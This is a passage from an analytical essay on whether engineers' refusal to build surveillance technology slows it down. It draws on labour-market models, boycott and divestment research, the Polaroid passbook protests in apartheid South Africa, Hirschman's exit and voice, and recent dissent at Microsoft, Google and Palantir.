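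Executive pay seems to follow the same pattern. Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski, in *Social stigma and executive compensation* (2018), found that chief executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling earned more than comparable executives elsewhere. The extra money may make up for a damaged reputation, but it could also reflect the difficulty of running a company that faces regulatory action and lawsuits.

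Schneider and colleagues ran laboratory experiments to separate the effect of a job's immorality from that of its other features. In the first, 240 participants competed over 15 rounds for jobs advising a client who had to choose among ten options. The job was harmless in some markets, but in others the worker had to dishonestly recommend the one option that cost the client money and reduced a donation for treating children with malaria. Pay for the harmless job fell towards 2.90 Swiss francs, roughly what one would expect if workers cared only about money. The dishonest job paid between 1.50 and 3 francs more, and the gap widened over the rounds. Refusal also reduced the amount of harmful work. The harmless markets settled at six jobs a round, while the dishonest ones stayed below four on average.

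The second experiment is closer to the situation MacAskill describes. Of its 354 participants, 144 could take jobs that involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which lobbies against gun controls. The others competed for harmless or beneficial jobs. This time the researchers fixed the number of jobs at four a round. If people asked for too much money, simulated workers did the jobs instead, so refusing could not reduce the amount of work done. Many of those offered the harmful jobs were still reluctant to take them, and pay for that work averaged 0.95 francs in the last five rounds, nearly twice the 0.50 expected from people who cared only about money. In the model's terms, *d* was zero, with pay rising and employment unchanged.

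A premium therefore shows that some workers dislike a job enough to give up money to avoid it, and that the employer bears a cost. If 1,000 specialists earn $400,000 each, the middle of the range Belfield reported for AI specialists, and 100 of them refuse, with *e* and *d* both at 0.5, the employer pays $18 million more a year for 5 per cent less work. But a premium alone does not show how much work went undone. In the model, that loss is *d* times the rise in pay. If refusal raises pay by 9 per cent, a customer with a *d* of 0.5 buys 4.5 per cent less work, while a customer with a fixed need buys as much as before.

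### Whether AI agents make engineers easier to replace

By late 2026, an employer who loses an engineer can hire a replacement or give part of the job to AI agents, which are programs that can write and test code with little supervision. Staff at Google and DeepMind already see AI as a threat to their bargaining power, but this belief does not show that an agent has finished a surveillance project that engineers had refused to build.

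Under the model, their worry seems reasonable. If agents take over half of the specialists' work and 10 per cent of the specialists refuse, they withhold only 5 per cent of the total. Employers can also buy more of the agents' time fairly easily, so we can set the elasticity of supply at 5 for agents and 0.5 for people, which averages 2.75. With *d* still at 0.5, the refusal reduces the work by about 0.8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without agents. These numbers too are only illustrative, and they are based on the assumption that agents can do everything the specialists do.

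If AI agents cannot do everything, the people who remain may become harder to replace. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and answer for it to the customer, and on secret projects that person usually needs a security clearance. When an engineer who directs twenty agents quits, the project loses much more work than when one who codes alone does, at least until a successor has learned the system. Leverage would then shift from many programmers to far fewer supervisors. The supervisors might organise more easily than thousands of programmers could, but managers could also choose them for their loyalty.

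An employer that relies on AI agents also depends on the companies that supply them. The Pentagon faced this problem in 2026, when Anthropic refused its terms. A supplier's refusal could affect many projects at once, rather than the single project an engineer's refusal affects. However, a customer can switch to another company's model or run a freely downloadable one on its own computers, so the supplier may be replaceable too.

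AI agents probably weaken refusal most in routine work, such as connecting a camera network to an existing database. They matter less where a project depends on new research or on access to a closed system. Much surveillance work is routine, so withholding labour is less likely to slow it. A project with fewer engineers also has fewer people who could tell a journalist about it.

### Worse replacements and gaps elsewhere

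Even where an employer can fill a post, the replacement may not do the work as well. In MacAskill's example, Sophie's substitute saves nine lives instead of ten. An employer normally offers a job to its preferred candidate first, so whoever takes it after a refusal is likely to be somewhat worse. The second choice may be almost as good in a large pool of similar engineers, but much worse in a small specialism.

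Objectors might also hope that a company with a bad reputation attracts less reliable people. Frank argues in *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy* that firms that let their staff feel they are doing something valuable, or at least causing no harm, have a powerful advantage in recruiting. An experiment described by IZA World of Labor gives this some support. Participants could join a "blue" group and receive 50 Norwegian kroner extra, or a "red" group, for which the researchers gave a similar sum to the Red Cross. They then decided how much of their own money to share with their group. Members of red groups shared more from the start and kept doing so, while co-operation in the blue groups soon collapsed.

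Some people join surveillance companies not for the money but because they believe that the police need better tools or that their country is in danger. Cassar and Meier cite a field experiment in which people who stuffed envelopes for a political campaign were 72 per cent more productive when working for the party they favoured than when working for its opponent. Engineers who believe in surveillance might similarly outperform those who have doubts. If so, refusal by the doubters could leave a company with a more committed and perhaps faster staff.

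Another reply to the replaceability argument is that it compares the refuser only with the immediate replacement and leaves out the job changes that follow. If an engineer turns down a job at a surveillance company, the person who takes it leaves another job, which a third person fills, and so on. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls this the "Iteration Effect".

Whether surveillance development slows down depends on where the chain of replacements leads. If the replacement comes from another surveillance company that then struggles to hire, the industry has lost some labour. If the replacement comes from a hospital-software firm, surveillance development doesn't slow and hospitals may lose out, unless the refuser goes to work for that firm, in which case the two engineers have swapped jobs. People who refuse can therefore do some good in their next job even if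 they don't delay the work they turned down. But to slow surveillance development as a whole, they need to be in a field where employers all along the chain are short of people, as Belfield thought was the case in AI research.

### Refusals that change nothing

Some people would refuse even if they knew refusing would make no difference. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a family to support, is struggling to find work when he hears of a post in chemical weapons research. He opposes such weapons, but if he turns the post down, it will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

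If only the results mattered, George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this overlooked each person's special responsibility for what he himself does, as distinct from what others do when he stands aside. He also thought a person cannot be expected to give up the commitments around which he has built his life whenever doing so would produce a greater total benefit.

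MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that George has a strong reason to refuse, but thinks that few graduates are in George's position. Many have no deep commitment against the industry they might join, and others may have misunderstood what their commitment requires. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did so to fund Karl Marx's research, and in MacAskill's view this showed more integrity than leaving would have. The comparison is less helpful for an engineer whose job is to build what he or she opposes, because Engels worked in an ordinary business and did not make tools for use against communists.

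One participant in the second experiment by Schneider and colleagues behaved much as George would, withdrawing over moral concerns and giving up substantial earnings while knowing that this would not change the final donations. The same experiment gives some reason to take George's zealous rival seriously. Workers could pay a small sum to make their job less harmful, or more beneficial where the job did good. Those who had lied for gain in an earlier game paid in 16 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the rest. If scrupulous people stay away, their replacements may be less inclined to limit the harm.

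Williams's argument can justify a refusal, but it does not support the claim that refusal slows development. In his example, he stipulates that George's refusal speeds up the research. An engineer who turns down surveillance work to protect the people under surveillance needs labour-market evidence about who would take the job instead, while one who only wants to avoid taking part does not.

Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. On the next, each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a contribution can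 count as a share of the harm even when it is too small for anyone to perceive. The same holds for an engineer who writes one module of a city's face recognition system.

This answers people who say their part is too small to matter, but not those who say somebody else would do it. If one bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred beans between them, but they keep none if another bandit takes his place. Glover was reluctant to treat keeping one's hands clean as an absolute rule in such cases, and thought the consequences still had to count. But he also thought people overlook some of the consequences, including the effect of one person's refusal on what others are willing to do. A scientist who publicly turns down a weapons job may make a colleague hesitate to accept it.

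## The view that refusal works through shame, disclosure and law

Many supporters of refusal base their case on its indirect effects, such as its influence on colleagues. They accept that refusals rarely leave a surveillance project short of workers, but they expect refusals to reveal facts about the product, damage the company's reputation and win allies, some of whom can change the law.

Workers are well placed to start this process because they may learn what a product is for before the public does, as some Google employees did with Project Maven. People are more likely to believe someone who has risked a job to speak. If the process ends in a law, it avoids the replaceability argument, because a law can bind whoever takes over the work, as tobacco regulation binds every cigarette maker.

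A refusal can also fail because newspapers ignore the story, the company waits for the criticism to pass, or lawmakers have other priorities. The best evidence on how often companies concede comes from research on boycotts, much of it by Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University.

### Which boycotts win concessions

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) used newspaper reports of American boycotts between 1990 and 2005 to find out why some companies gave in and others did not. Companies were more likely to concede when their sales were falling or when the boycott received heavy media coverage, and coverage had more effect if their reputation had recently declined. King concluded that boycotts influence companies mainly by threatening their reputations.

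At least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession, according to estimates that King (2011) cites in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*. The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because those that no newspaper noticed would not count as prominent. Reporters may also prefer campaigns that already look likely to win, in which case coverage is partly a result of success. Some companies respond only by defending themselves. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 over the television programmes it sponsored, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional values.

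The 2011 study covers the same years but separates harm in the market, which King measured by falls in a company's share price, from harm to its image, measured by how often the national press covered the boycott. Demonstrations, celebrity supporters and an established organisation all brought more coverage, but none of them affected the share price. The share prices of companies with a good reputation fell less at first, but these companies attracted more coverage, and continuing coverage led to further falls. Large companies were vulnerable to both kinds of harm. These results suggest that shame is more likely to work on Google or Amazon than on an obscure maker of internet filters.

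King and Sarah Soule, a sociologist then at Cornell University, had earlier studied *New York Times* reports from 1962 to 1990 of protests against companies. Share prices fell by 0.4 to 1 per cent on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after, and longer stories led to larger falls, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. King and Soule had expected large protests and boycotts to do more damage than other protests, but neither size nor boycotting made a difference, according to BYU, where King then taught. They also found that protests hurt the share price more when they revealed unexpected information about the company. These findings favour the indirect view, since a few employees who disclose a damaging fact may achieve as much as a large protest.

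Surveillance companies often sell to governments. Even if a government doesn't care what the public thinks of a brand, its elected officials care what voters think of them. In *Blacklisted Businesses*, McDonnell and a co-author found that after a boycott, politicians returned more of the target's campaign donations and invited its managers to fewer congressional hearings, and the government awarded it fewer contracts. However, the study covered many kinds of companies, and an intelligence agency might be slower to drop a supplier it relied on.

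King later suggested, according to Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, that companies might do better to "wait it out", because activists on both the left and the right now target so many companies that the public cannot follow every campaign. The boycotts of 2026 face the same competition for attention.

### Why the share price may hardly move

The largest test of financial pressure was the campaign against apartheid, the system of racial separation that South Africa's white government enforced until the early 1990s. American campaigners pressed companies to leave the country and asked universities and pension funds to divest, or sell their shares in companies that stayed. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) examined how investors reacted to announcements of this pressure and of companies' departures.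 They found little discernible effect on the value of American banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They attributed this to how little business the companies had there.

According to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*, the researchers also suggested that the boycott mainly moved shares and operations from socially responsible owners to more indifferent investors and countries, which is another case of substitution.

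A boycott can succeed even when investors barely react. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and earns $20 million from a contract that campaigners oppose. If the boycott would cost it $30 million in lost sales, departing staff and managers' time, the company saves $10 million by dropping the contract. If investors expect it to do so, its market value will fall by only $20 million, or 0.2 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. In general, the company concedes when the boycott would cost more than the contract is worth, and its shareholders lose the smaller of the two amounts.

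By the same calculation, the boycott would fail if the contract were worth $2 billion. Shame should therefore work best on companies for which surveillance is a sideline, because a company that sells little else has to either resist the pressure or close.

Once a law bans the business, a company can no longer choose to accept the losses from a boycott and carry on. Sweden nearly passed such a law in 1974, when parliament tied 154 to 154 on a proposal to ban Swedish companies from investing in South Africa, Namibia and Portugal's African colonies. A member broke the tie by drawing a ballot from a box, and the ban failed. *Investor reactions to corporate decolonization* (Siming, 2026) studied eleven listed companies that the ban would have affected. Over the two trading days after the ban failed, their shares rose about 1.2 per cent more than expected from the market's movements.

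Since the ban had an even chance of passing, investors had presumably already marked the shares down by half of what they thought it would cost. The full cost would then be about 2.4 per cent of the companies' value. This figure is rough, because it comes from a few days' trading in eleven companies, and the rise on the first day alone was not statistically significant. Of the ten studies Siming lists of American companies that left South Africa, three found that the companies did better than the market, five found that they did worse and two found no difference. The Swedish vote has the advantage of having been decided by chance, so nothing about the companies themselves can explain the rise in their shares. The rise suggests that investors were more worried about losing the business than about the embarrassment of keeping it.

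### Polaroid and the passbooks

The campaign against apartheid also produced an early case of employees organising against a surveillance product. South Africa's government required black people to carry a passbook, which held a photograph and details of the holder's employment, taxes, offences and right to live in an area. The police could demand it at any time and arrest anyone who did not have it. In 1960 they fired on a demonstration against the passbooks at Sharpeville and killed 69 people.

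Polaroid, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was known for its instant cameras and for hiring and promoting black workers. In 1970 two of those workers, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, noticed a sample identity card on a bulletin board at headquarters. Dissent's *When Polaroid Workers Fought Apartheid* recounts that the card showed a black colleague's face with an African name and the words "Department of the Mines". Hunter and Williams read about South Africa and learned that Polaroid was selling identification equipment there. One weekend they put up leaflets at work that read "Polaroid imprisons black people in 60 seconds". Hunter told the Boston broadcaster GBH that the police were looking for them by Monday because they had signed in with their own identity cards.

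The equipment was the ID-2, which Polaroid had introduced in 1966. It photographed a person and a card of personal details, then sealed both images in plastic. It could produce 200 cards an hour. According to *Polaroid in Südafrika*, by the art historian Jelonnek (2019), several American states used it for driving licences and banks used it for credit cards. On 6 October Polaroid told its staff there was no sign that South Africa was using the ID-2 to enforce apartheid. It said that its distributor, Frank & Hirsch, had sold the system only to industrial firms and to the country's army and air force.

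Two days later about 200 people, many of them Polaroid workers, rallied near the headquarters. *Actions at Polaroid* (Contreas, 1971), an activist's account, lists three demands made by Hunter and Williams's group, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. The group wanted Polaroid to leave South Africa completely, announce its position in both countries at once, and give its South African profits to African liberation groups.

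On 21 October Polaroid said it would stop selling any product, including film, that might be used for passbooks. The group called a boycott on 27 October, asking people everywhere to stop buying Polaroid products until the company met its demands. Dissent describes this as the first call to boycott an American company over its dealings with South Africa. Polaroid had therefore conceded the most embarrassing part of its South African business before the group called the boycott. That fits the calculation above, because the business was small. Frank & Hirsch had sold only 65 of the ID-2 systems at $7,200 each, a total of $468,000.

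Polaroid would not leave the country. In November it published advertisements saying that it abhorred apartheid but needed time to decide what to do, and it sent four employees to South Africa to investigate. In January 1971 it announced what it called an experiment. The company would stay but sell nothing to the government, including the army and police. Frank & Hirsch would raise its black workers' pay and train them for better jobs, and Polaroid would help fund education for black South Africans. Pay at the distributor did improve. But South Africa's labour minister promised to act if the firm put a non-white worker in authority over a white one, and no employer could give its staff the vote or the right to move freely.

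Some of Polaroid's money did reach the liberation groups, against the company's wishes. A community organisation in Boston gave them $10,000 it had received from Polaroid, according to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*.

In early 1971 the protesters forced their way on stage before Polaroid's founder, Edwin Land, was due to speak to a meeting of physicists in New York. A week later, Polaroid fired Hunter and Clyde Walton, another of the group's leaders. Dissent says Williams had already resigned in protest, while Hunter and the African Activist Archive say Polaroid fired him. Jelonnek, following a journalist who wrote in 1971, describes his departure as forced, which might explain both versions. Hunter also says managers warned other staff, who had no union, that they and their relatives would be fired if they joined in. The campaign continued from outside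 the company, with secret help from some remaining employees, but gradually lost momentum.

### The hidden sales and the exit

For six years Polaroid's ban on selling to the government seemed to be in force. In 1977 the Boston Globe reporter Robert Lenzner found that Polaroid's distributor, Frank & Hirsch, had been secretly supplying the government all along. Frank & Hirsch disguised the sales by passing them through a Johannesburg pharmacy and packing the goods in unmarked cartons. The Globe printed a receipt showing that the Bantu Reference Bureau, which produced the passbooks, had bought Polaroid goods.

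Polaroid's managers denied knowing that their distributor had broken the agreement, according to UW Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa*. On 21 November 1977 the company cut all business ties with South Africa, becoming the first major American firm to leave for political reasons.

The protest probably contributed to this, although its leaders had left Polaroid years before. They had pushed the company into a public promise, and that promise made the receipt a scandal. Without it, Lenzner could have reported only that Polaroid sold film to a government that many other American companies also dealt with. Nobody enforced the promise for six years, but it was of some use once a reporter checked whether the company had kept it.

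### What the passbook system lost

The South African government never depended heavily on Polaroid. Baker reported in *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid*, an article for Harvard's student newspaper, that by the company's own figures Polaroid equipment took 20 per cent of passbook photographs in 1970. In April 1971 a group of Polaroid employees defending the company put the share at 10 per cent. They said the photographs were taken with ordinary Polaroid cameras and with other American companies' identification cameras loaded with Polaroid film. Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers*, an activist article, claimed however that South Africa was using Polaroid's ID-2 to produce all 15 million passbooks.

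The activists' claim is almost certainly wrong. Jelonnek could not find any passbook that matched the ID-2's format or plastic seal, and no one has proved that the system was used for passbooks on a large scale. According to the employees' letter, 52 of the 65 systems went to private companies and 13 to the military. Polaroid was supplying the passbook programme, as the protesters said, but they seem to have misidentified the product that mattered most.

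If the 20 per cent figure is correct, other suppliers would have had to increase their output by a quarter to replace Polaroid, or by about a ninth if its share was 10 per cent. Neither increase seems difficult for a government to arrange with years of warning. Thomas Wyman, a Polaroid vice-president, admitted to a congressional subcommittee in 1971 that ending direct sales to the government might achieve nothing, because buyers could still get film for existing systems indirectly, as the 1977 receipt later confirmed.

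It is not clear who supplied the photographs after that, since neither Jelonnek nor Dissent names a successor to Polaroid. The other American camera makers are obvious candidates, as are dealers who could still buy Polaroid film abroad. The government could also have used conventional photography, since it had been issuing passbooks since the 1950s, well before the ID-2 existed. The pass laws stayed in force until 1986, more than eight years after Polaroid left. There is no sign that the government stopped issuing passbooks for lack of photographs, so the known net delay is zero.

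The protest may have had the less visible effect of keeping South Africa's passbooks from improving. Officials had long struggled with passbooks that came in varying formats, took immense labour to produce and had plastic covers that people could peel off. Jelonnek points out that the ID-2 could have helped with all three problems. If nobody had objected in 1970, Polaroid might eventually have sold the government a system that was faster and harder to forge. But there is no evidence that officials had planned to buy the ID-2 for passbooks, and Polaroid's staff said the company's contract already forbade such sales.

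The people who had to carry the passbooks did obstruct the system. Many forged or altered them, and so many reported theirs lost that the central bureau at times could not cope. They risked prison or forced labour on farms, far more than Polaroid's workers risked, and their resistance did not depend on whether a supplier stayed.

### From Polaroid to the sanctions law

Supporters of the indirect view can reply that the Polaroid protest mattered because it helped start a movement that led to American sanctions, and that passbook photographs are therefore the wrong measure of its success.

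The historian Eric Morgan defends the first part of this account in *The World Is Watching* (2006). He argues that Polaroid's experiment led other American companies to question their presence in South Africa and inspired students at Harvard and elsewhere to campaign for divestment. The experiment also influenced Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors. In 1977 Sullivan drew up the Sullivan Principles, which asked American companies to treat their South African workers as they would workers at home, and hundreds of companies signed them.

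The Sullivan Principles complicate the claim that the protesters succeeded, because they followed Polaroid's response to the protest rather than the protesters' demand that it leave South Africa. They gave companies a respectable reason to stay, and because they concerned the treatment of staff, a company could follow them and still sell to the state. Sullivan eventually decided they had failed, and in 1987 he called for a total boycott of South Africa. The Polaroid protest may therefore have delayed some companies' departure while encouraging others to leave. Morgan believes this kind of engagement had to fail before a larger movement for complete withdrawal could begin.

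By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had sold shares in companies with South African business. In 1986 Congress overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto to pass the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which imposed economic sanctions. The protest is directly linked to this law through Hunter and Williams, who testified to Congress in 1971. Hunter says that they also spoke to Ron Dellums, a congressman who later introduced legislation against apartheid.

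But fifteen years passed between that testimony and the law. South African police killed schoolchildren in Soweto in 1976, and a revolt spread through the black townships in the mid-1980s. Both drew far more attention in America than the Polaroid protest had. The campaign for sanctions was also older than the workers' group, whose allies cited an existing United Nations call for a complete economic boycott. Congress would very probably have faced demands for sanctions even if Hunter and Williams had never seen the card on the bulletin board. The protest may have brought the law forward or won it a few more supporters, but nobody can say how much difference it made.

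The American sanctions law did not end the passbooks, because South Africa repealed the pass laws in mid-1986, a few months before Congress overrode Reagan's veto. Fear of sanctions may have helped persuade the government, but the township revolt and the cost of enforcing laws that millions of people disobeyed may also have played a part.

The evidence therefore becomes weaker the further an effect is from the workplace. The protest almost certainly caused Polaroid's ban on sales to the passbook programme, which came within two weeks of the first rally. It probably contributed to the 1977 exit, and it plausibly influenced Sullivan and the students. Its effect on the 1986 law is a guess. A single famous case also cannot show how often such protests succeed, since people remember Polaroid partly because it gave way. A better test would be whether the other camera makers whose equipment took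 passbook photographs stayed longer than Polaroid without a protest. But the Polaroid employees who mentioned those firms in 1971 did not name them, calling them only "other US companies".

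## The view that leaving gives up influence

Some people who dislike what their company builds think they should stay and argue. An engineer who quits over a surveillance contract can no longer see what the company is building or object to it in meetings, and the colleagues who remain probably mind the work less than the engineer did.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave these two choices their usual names, exit and voice, in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving an organisation or no longer buying from it, and voice means staying and trying to change it by complaining. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways served their customers badly even though lorries competed with them, and he concluded that the competition had made the service worse. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways no longer heard from the people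 most likely to complain, and public money covered the railways' financial losses.

A surveillance company could lose its critics in the same way. Suppose 55 of its 100 engineers oppose a face recognition contract and 15 of those opponents resign. If their replacements don't object to the work, only 40 opponents remain, and they are no longer a majority. The new engineers may also do less to limit the harm, as the experiments by Schneider and colleagues suggested.

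### Microsoft's case for keeping military customers

Companies make the same argument about refusing customers. In October 2018, the month Google dropped out of the bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, anonymous Microsoft employees published an article urging the company not to bid, according to CRN's *Microsoft President On U.S. Military Contracts*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, addressed the wider debate in Microsoft's blog post *Technology and the US military* (2018). He wrote that nobody could expect wise decisions about military AI if the people who knew most about the technology withdrew from the conversation, and that leaving the market would reduce Microsoft's chance to influence how the technology was used.

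Smith told the news network Cheddar that Microsoft would be more persuasive if it stayed engaged (Versano and Heath, 2018). He pointed out that the company had sued the federal government several times over surveillance and immigration. The lawsuits show that a supplier can oppose a government it sells to, but a company can also sue or lobby without selling anything to the military. A supplier mostly gains knowledge of how the customer uses its products, which helps only if the supplier is prepared to act on it.

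By December, Smith had made it harder for Microsoft to act by promising the US military "all the technology we create. Full stop", as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Microsoft reaffirms support for DOD* (2018). A company that keeps such a promise can advise the Pentagon but cannot threaten to withhold technology. Microsoft did restrain a military customer's surveillance in 2025, but it did so by cutting off services to Israel's Unit 8200, which is a form of exit.

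Smith also offered to help employees move to another team if they objected to a project. They would keep their jobs and their access to senior managers, but the project's team would lose its critics much as if they had resigned.

### A model in which voting beats leaving

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies mathematically, using pollution as its example. In the model, each firm does harm worth *h* to the world unless it spends *d* on clean technology, so the change is worth making when *h* is greater than *d*. Everyone knows both figures. Some people are purely selfish, but others are "socially responsible", meaning that their decisions count other people's gains and losses at a fraction *λ* of their own. Socially responsible people care about results and would not boycott a firm just to avoid being involved in the harm it does.

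In the model, voice is a binding vote of shareholders. Suppose *r* shareholders own equal parts of a firm. Clean technology would cost each of them *d/r*. Each votes as if his or her own vote will decide the matter, and so votes for clean technology if

*λ[h − (1 − 1/r)d] > d/r*

The left side is the harm avoided minus the cost to the other shareholders, all multiplied by *λ*, which is how much the voter cares about other people. The right side is the voter's own loss. With very many shareholders, that loss is close to zero, so anyone with a *λ* above zero votes for the change whenever *h* is greater than *d*. A majority that cares even slightly about others therefore makes the right decision. Shareholders who voted against the change also pay their share, so nobody can leave the cost to others.

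The paper illustrates this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million on incinerating a toxic substance that would otherwise do an estimated $350 million of harm, but did not. A family that owned about a fifth of DuPont would have lost $3.8 million by voting for incineration, while an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents.

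Boycotts do worse in the model because they lower the price of the dirty firms' goods, which encourages selfish customers to buy more. If a fraction *v* of consumers boycott, the number of firms out of *N* that become clean is

*n = vN − dv(1 − v)/τ*

Here *τ* measures how steeply the price falls as supply increases. With 100 firms, *d/τ* equal to 50 and a tenth of consumers boycotting, only five or six firms change. Boycotters pay more for clean goods while everybody benefits, so nobody joins unless the most responsible consumers care enough to pay about three-quarters of one firm's clean-up cost by themselves. Selling shares in dirty firms has much the same weaknesses.

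Broccardo and colleagues expect that refusing to work would resemble a consumer boycott but be more effective where skilled workers are hard to replace. If one employer dominates the market for some skill, a large enough group of workers could force that employer to change by refusing to work for it, without losing anything themselves.

Voice also depends on what the majority wants. If most shareholders are purely selfish, they will vote against clean technology, but a minority that boycotts or sells its shares may still persuade a few firms to change.

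### What changes when objectors have no vote

In this model, voice succeeds through a binding vote, which managers have to obey. Employees who stay at a surveillance company have no such vote, and managers can ignore their petitions. The paper mentions that workers can complain, but it does not model complaints.

Speaking up also costs an employee much more than it costs an investor. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and thinks that objecting openly carries a one-in-ten chance of being fired and spending six months out of work. The expected loss is $20,000, about 100,000 times the 19 cents that the investor in the DuPont example would lose. Many engineers also receive part of their pay in company stock. According to an earlier summary of the research by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020), in *Exit vs. Voice*, even a manager with stock options bears too much of the cost of a cleaner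 policy to choose it as often as society would want.

Another doubtful assumption is that everyone knows about the harm. Colleagues may disagree about whether licence-plate readers do more harm than good, and engineers who work on one part of a system may not know how the customer uses it. Even shareholders may have no effective vote if one person controls the company.

The biggest limitation the 2022 paper acknowledges is that its model treats people's values as fixed. Exit may change what other people care about. Newspapers can report on a boycott each time someone famous joins it, but they will probably cover a shareholder vote twice at most. The model therefore leaves out most of what supporters of shaming and disclosure hope to achieve. It provides a good argument for giving staff a binding say over contracts, but little reason for staff without one to stay.

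### Why voice needs the threat of exit

Hirschman did not think people had to choose between exit and voice. He thought complaints worked better when the people making them might leave.

Suppose 50 engineers object to a contract. Their managers expect one in five to resign if the company ignores them, and each departure would cost $300,000 in recruitment and lost work. Ignoring the objectors would cost the company about $3 million, so it would be better off giving up a contract that earns $2 million, but not one that earns $20 million. If the managers know that none of the engineers will ever resign, the expected cost is zero. People who have already left can't threaten to leave, so objectors have the most leverage while they are still employed and seem ready to resign.

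Hirschman also saw how an organisation could make its critics harmless. Some officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration had doubts about the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Their colleagues let them voice these doubts, but came to expect the doubts and discounted them in advance. Something similar could happen to an engineer known as the team's privacy critic.

Companies can also fire employees who criticize them, as Google did after the sit-ins of 2024. An employee who stays and is then fired loses both access and influence, as well as the chance to choose when to leave.

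### What activists think works

The available evidence on which tactics have worked best is mostly opinion. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched a large archive of American newspapers for protests and other actions by Google and Microsoft workers up to March 2025. Of the 11,859 articles found, 154 were relevant, and these described 153 actions. Anonymous leaks and mild internal protests such as petitions were the most common, with 33 each, followed by 25 lawsuits. Only nine were resignations in protest, and one was a strike.

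Few of these actions were about surveillance. The largest group, 43, concerned pay, benefits and other working conditions, while five concerned ICE and one policing. The figures also leave out anything newspapers didn't report, and reporters would rarely hear of an engineer who left quietly.

To compare tactics, Abdalla consulted eight current and former employees of large technology companies. Activists from Google and Microsoft were shown four tactics at a time and picked the ones with the most and least impact, then did the same for risk. A tactic's score is the share of times they picked it as highest minus the share of times they picked it as lowest, so it can range from −1 to 1. Only five people completed the ranking. Their scores for some of the lawful tactics were:

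| Tactic | Perceived impact | Perceived risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forming a union | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Striking | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Lobbying | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| Quitting in public protest | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Refusing to build something | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Quitting in protest inside the company | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Petitions and other mild internal protest | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Complaining to the personnel department | −0.58 | −0.03 |
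| Quitting quietly | −0.75 | −0.05 |

The activists thought quitting in public was far more effective than quitting quietly. Abdalla calls the difference in risk small, and it is less than half the difference in impact, but quitting in public still scored clearly higher on risk. Public critics may find it harder to get another job, and some have signed agreements not to disparage their former employer.

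These scores measure perceptions of the tactics, not their results. They are also relative, so a negative score means that a tactic was rated poorly compared with the others on the list, which doesn't necessarily mean it backfired. The activists largely agreed with one another, but people who have taken part in the same campaigns could share the same mistakes. They may also think highly of public protest because they have risked their own jobs for it.

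If the activists are right, whether an objector stays or leaves matters less than whether others join in or find out. Among these tactics, they scored forming a union highest, which people do by staying, and leaving silently lowest. Petitions and private complaints, the usual forms of voice, also ranked low. But a union takes time, and it scored only 0.03 for immediate impact.

Abdalla gives arguments for and against staying. Insiders have better information and know the decision-makers, and their petitions have historically had more effect than outsiders'. But many workers feel too insignificant to change anything and suspect that a company would not keep anyone who seriously threatened its business.

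### Dissent inside Palantir

Palantir is a hard case for the view that employees have more influence if they stay, because government work is central to its business and its chief executive, Alex Karp, defends that work in public. In April 2025, ICE awarded Palantir $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to arrest and tracking who leaves the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that ICE skipped competitive bidding on the grounds that only Palantir could do the work without unacceptable delays. If that was true, Palantir's engineers could have delayed the system by refusing to build it. But ICE needed a reason to avoid competition, and it may have exaggerated how hard Palantir was to replace.

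The first public protest came from thirteen former employees, who condemned Palantir's work for the Trump administration in a May 2025 letter to NPR (2025). They included engineers, managers and a former member of the privacy and civil liberties team. They said they had joined the company believing in its code of conduct, under which its software should protect the vulnerable. ICE renewed the contract in September, bringing its total value to about $60 million, roughly 2 per cent of Palantir's 2024 revenue. The company could have afforded to lose the contract, though giving it up might have endangered other government work.

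Palantir was so secretive about its work for ICE that some employees relied on news reports to learn about it, according to Futurism, citing reporting by WIRED. This weakens the argument that employees who leave give up information, since those who stay may not know more than the public.

Dissent grew at Palantir in January 2026, after federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, during protests against ICE in Minneapolis. "We need an understanding of our involvement here," one employee wrote on the company's internal chat (Fortune, 2026). Palantir's civil liberties team responded by updating an internal page on the company's work with ICE, arguing that the technology was helping to reduce risks. Staff might not have received this explanation if all the critics had resigned the year before, but it was a defense of the work.

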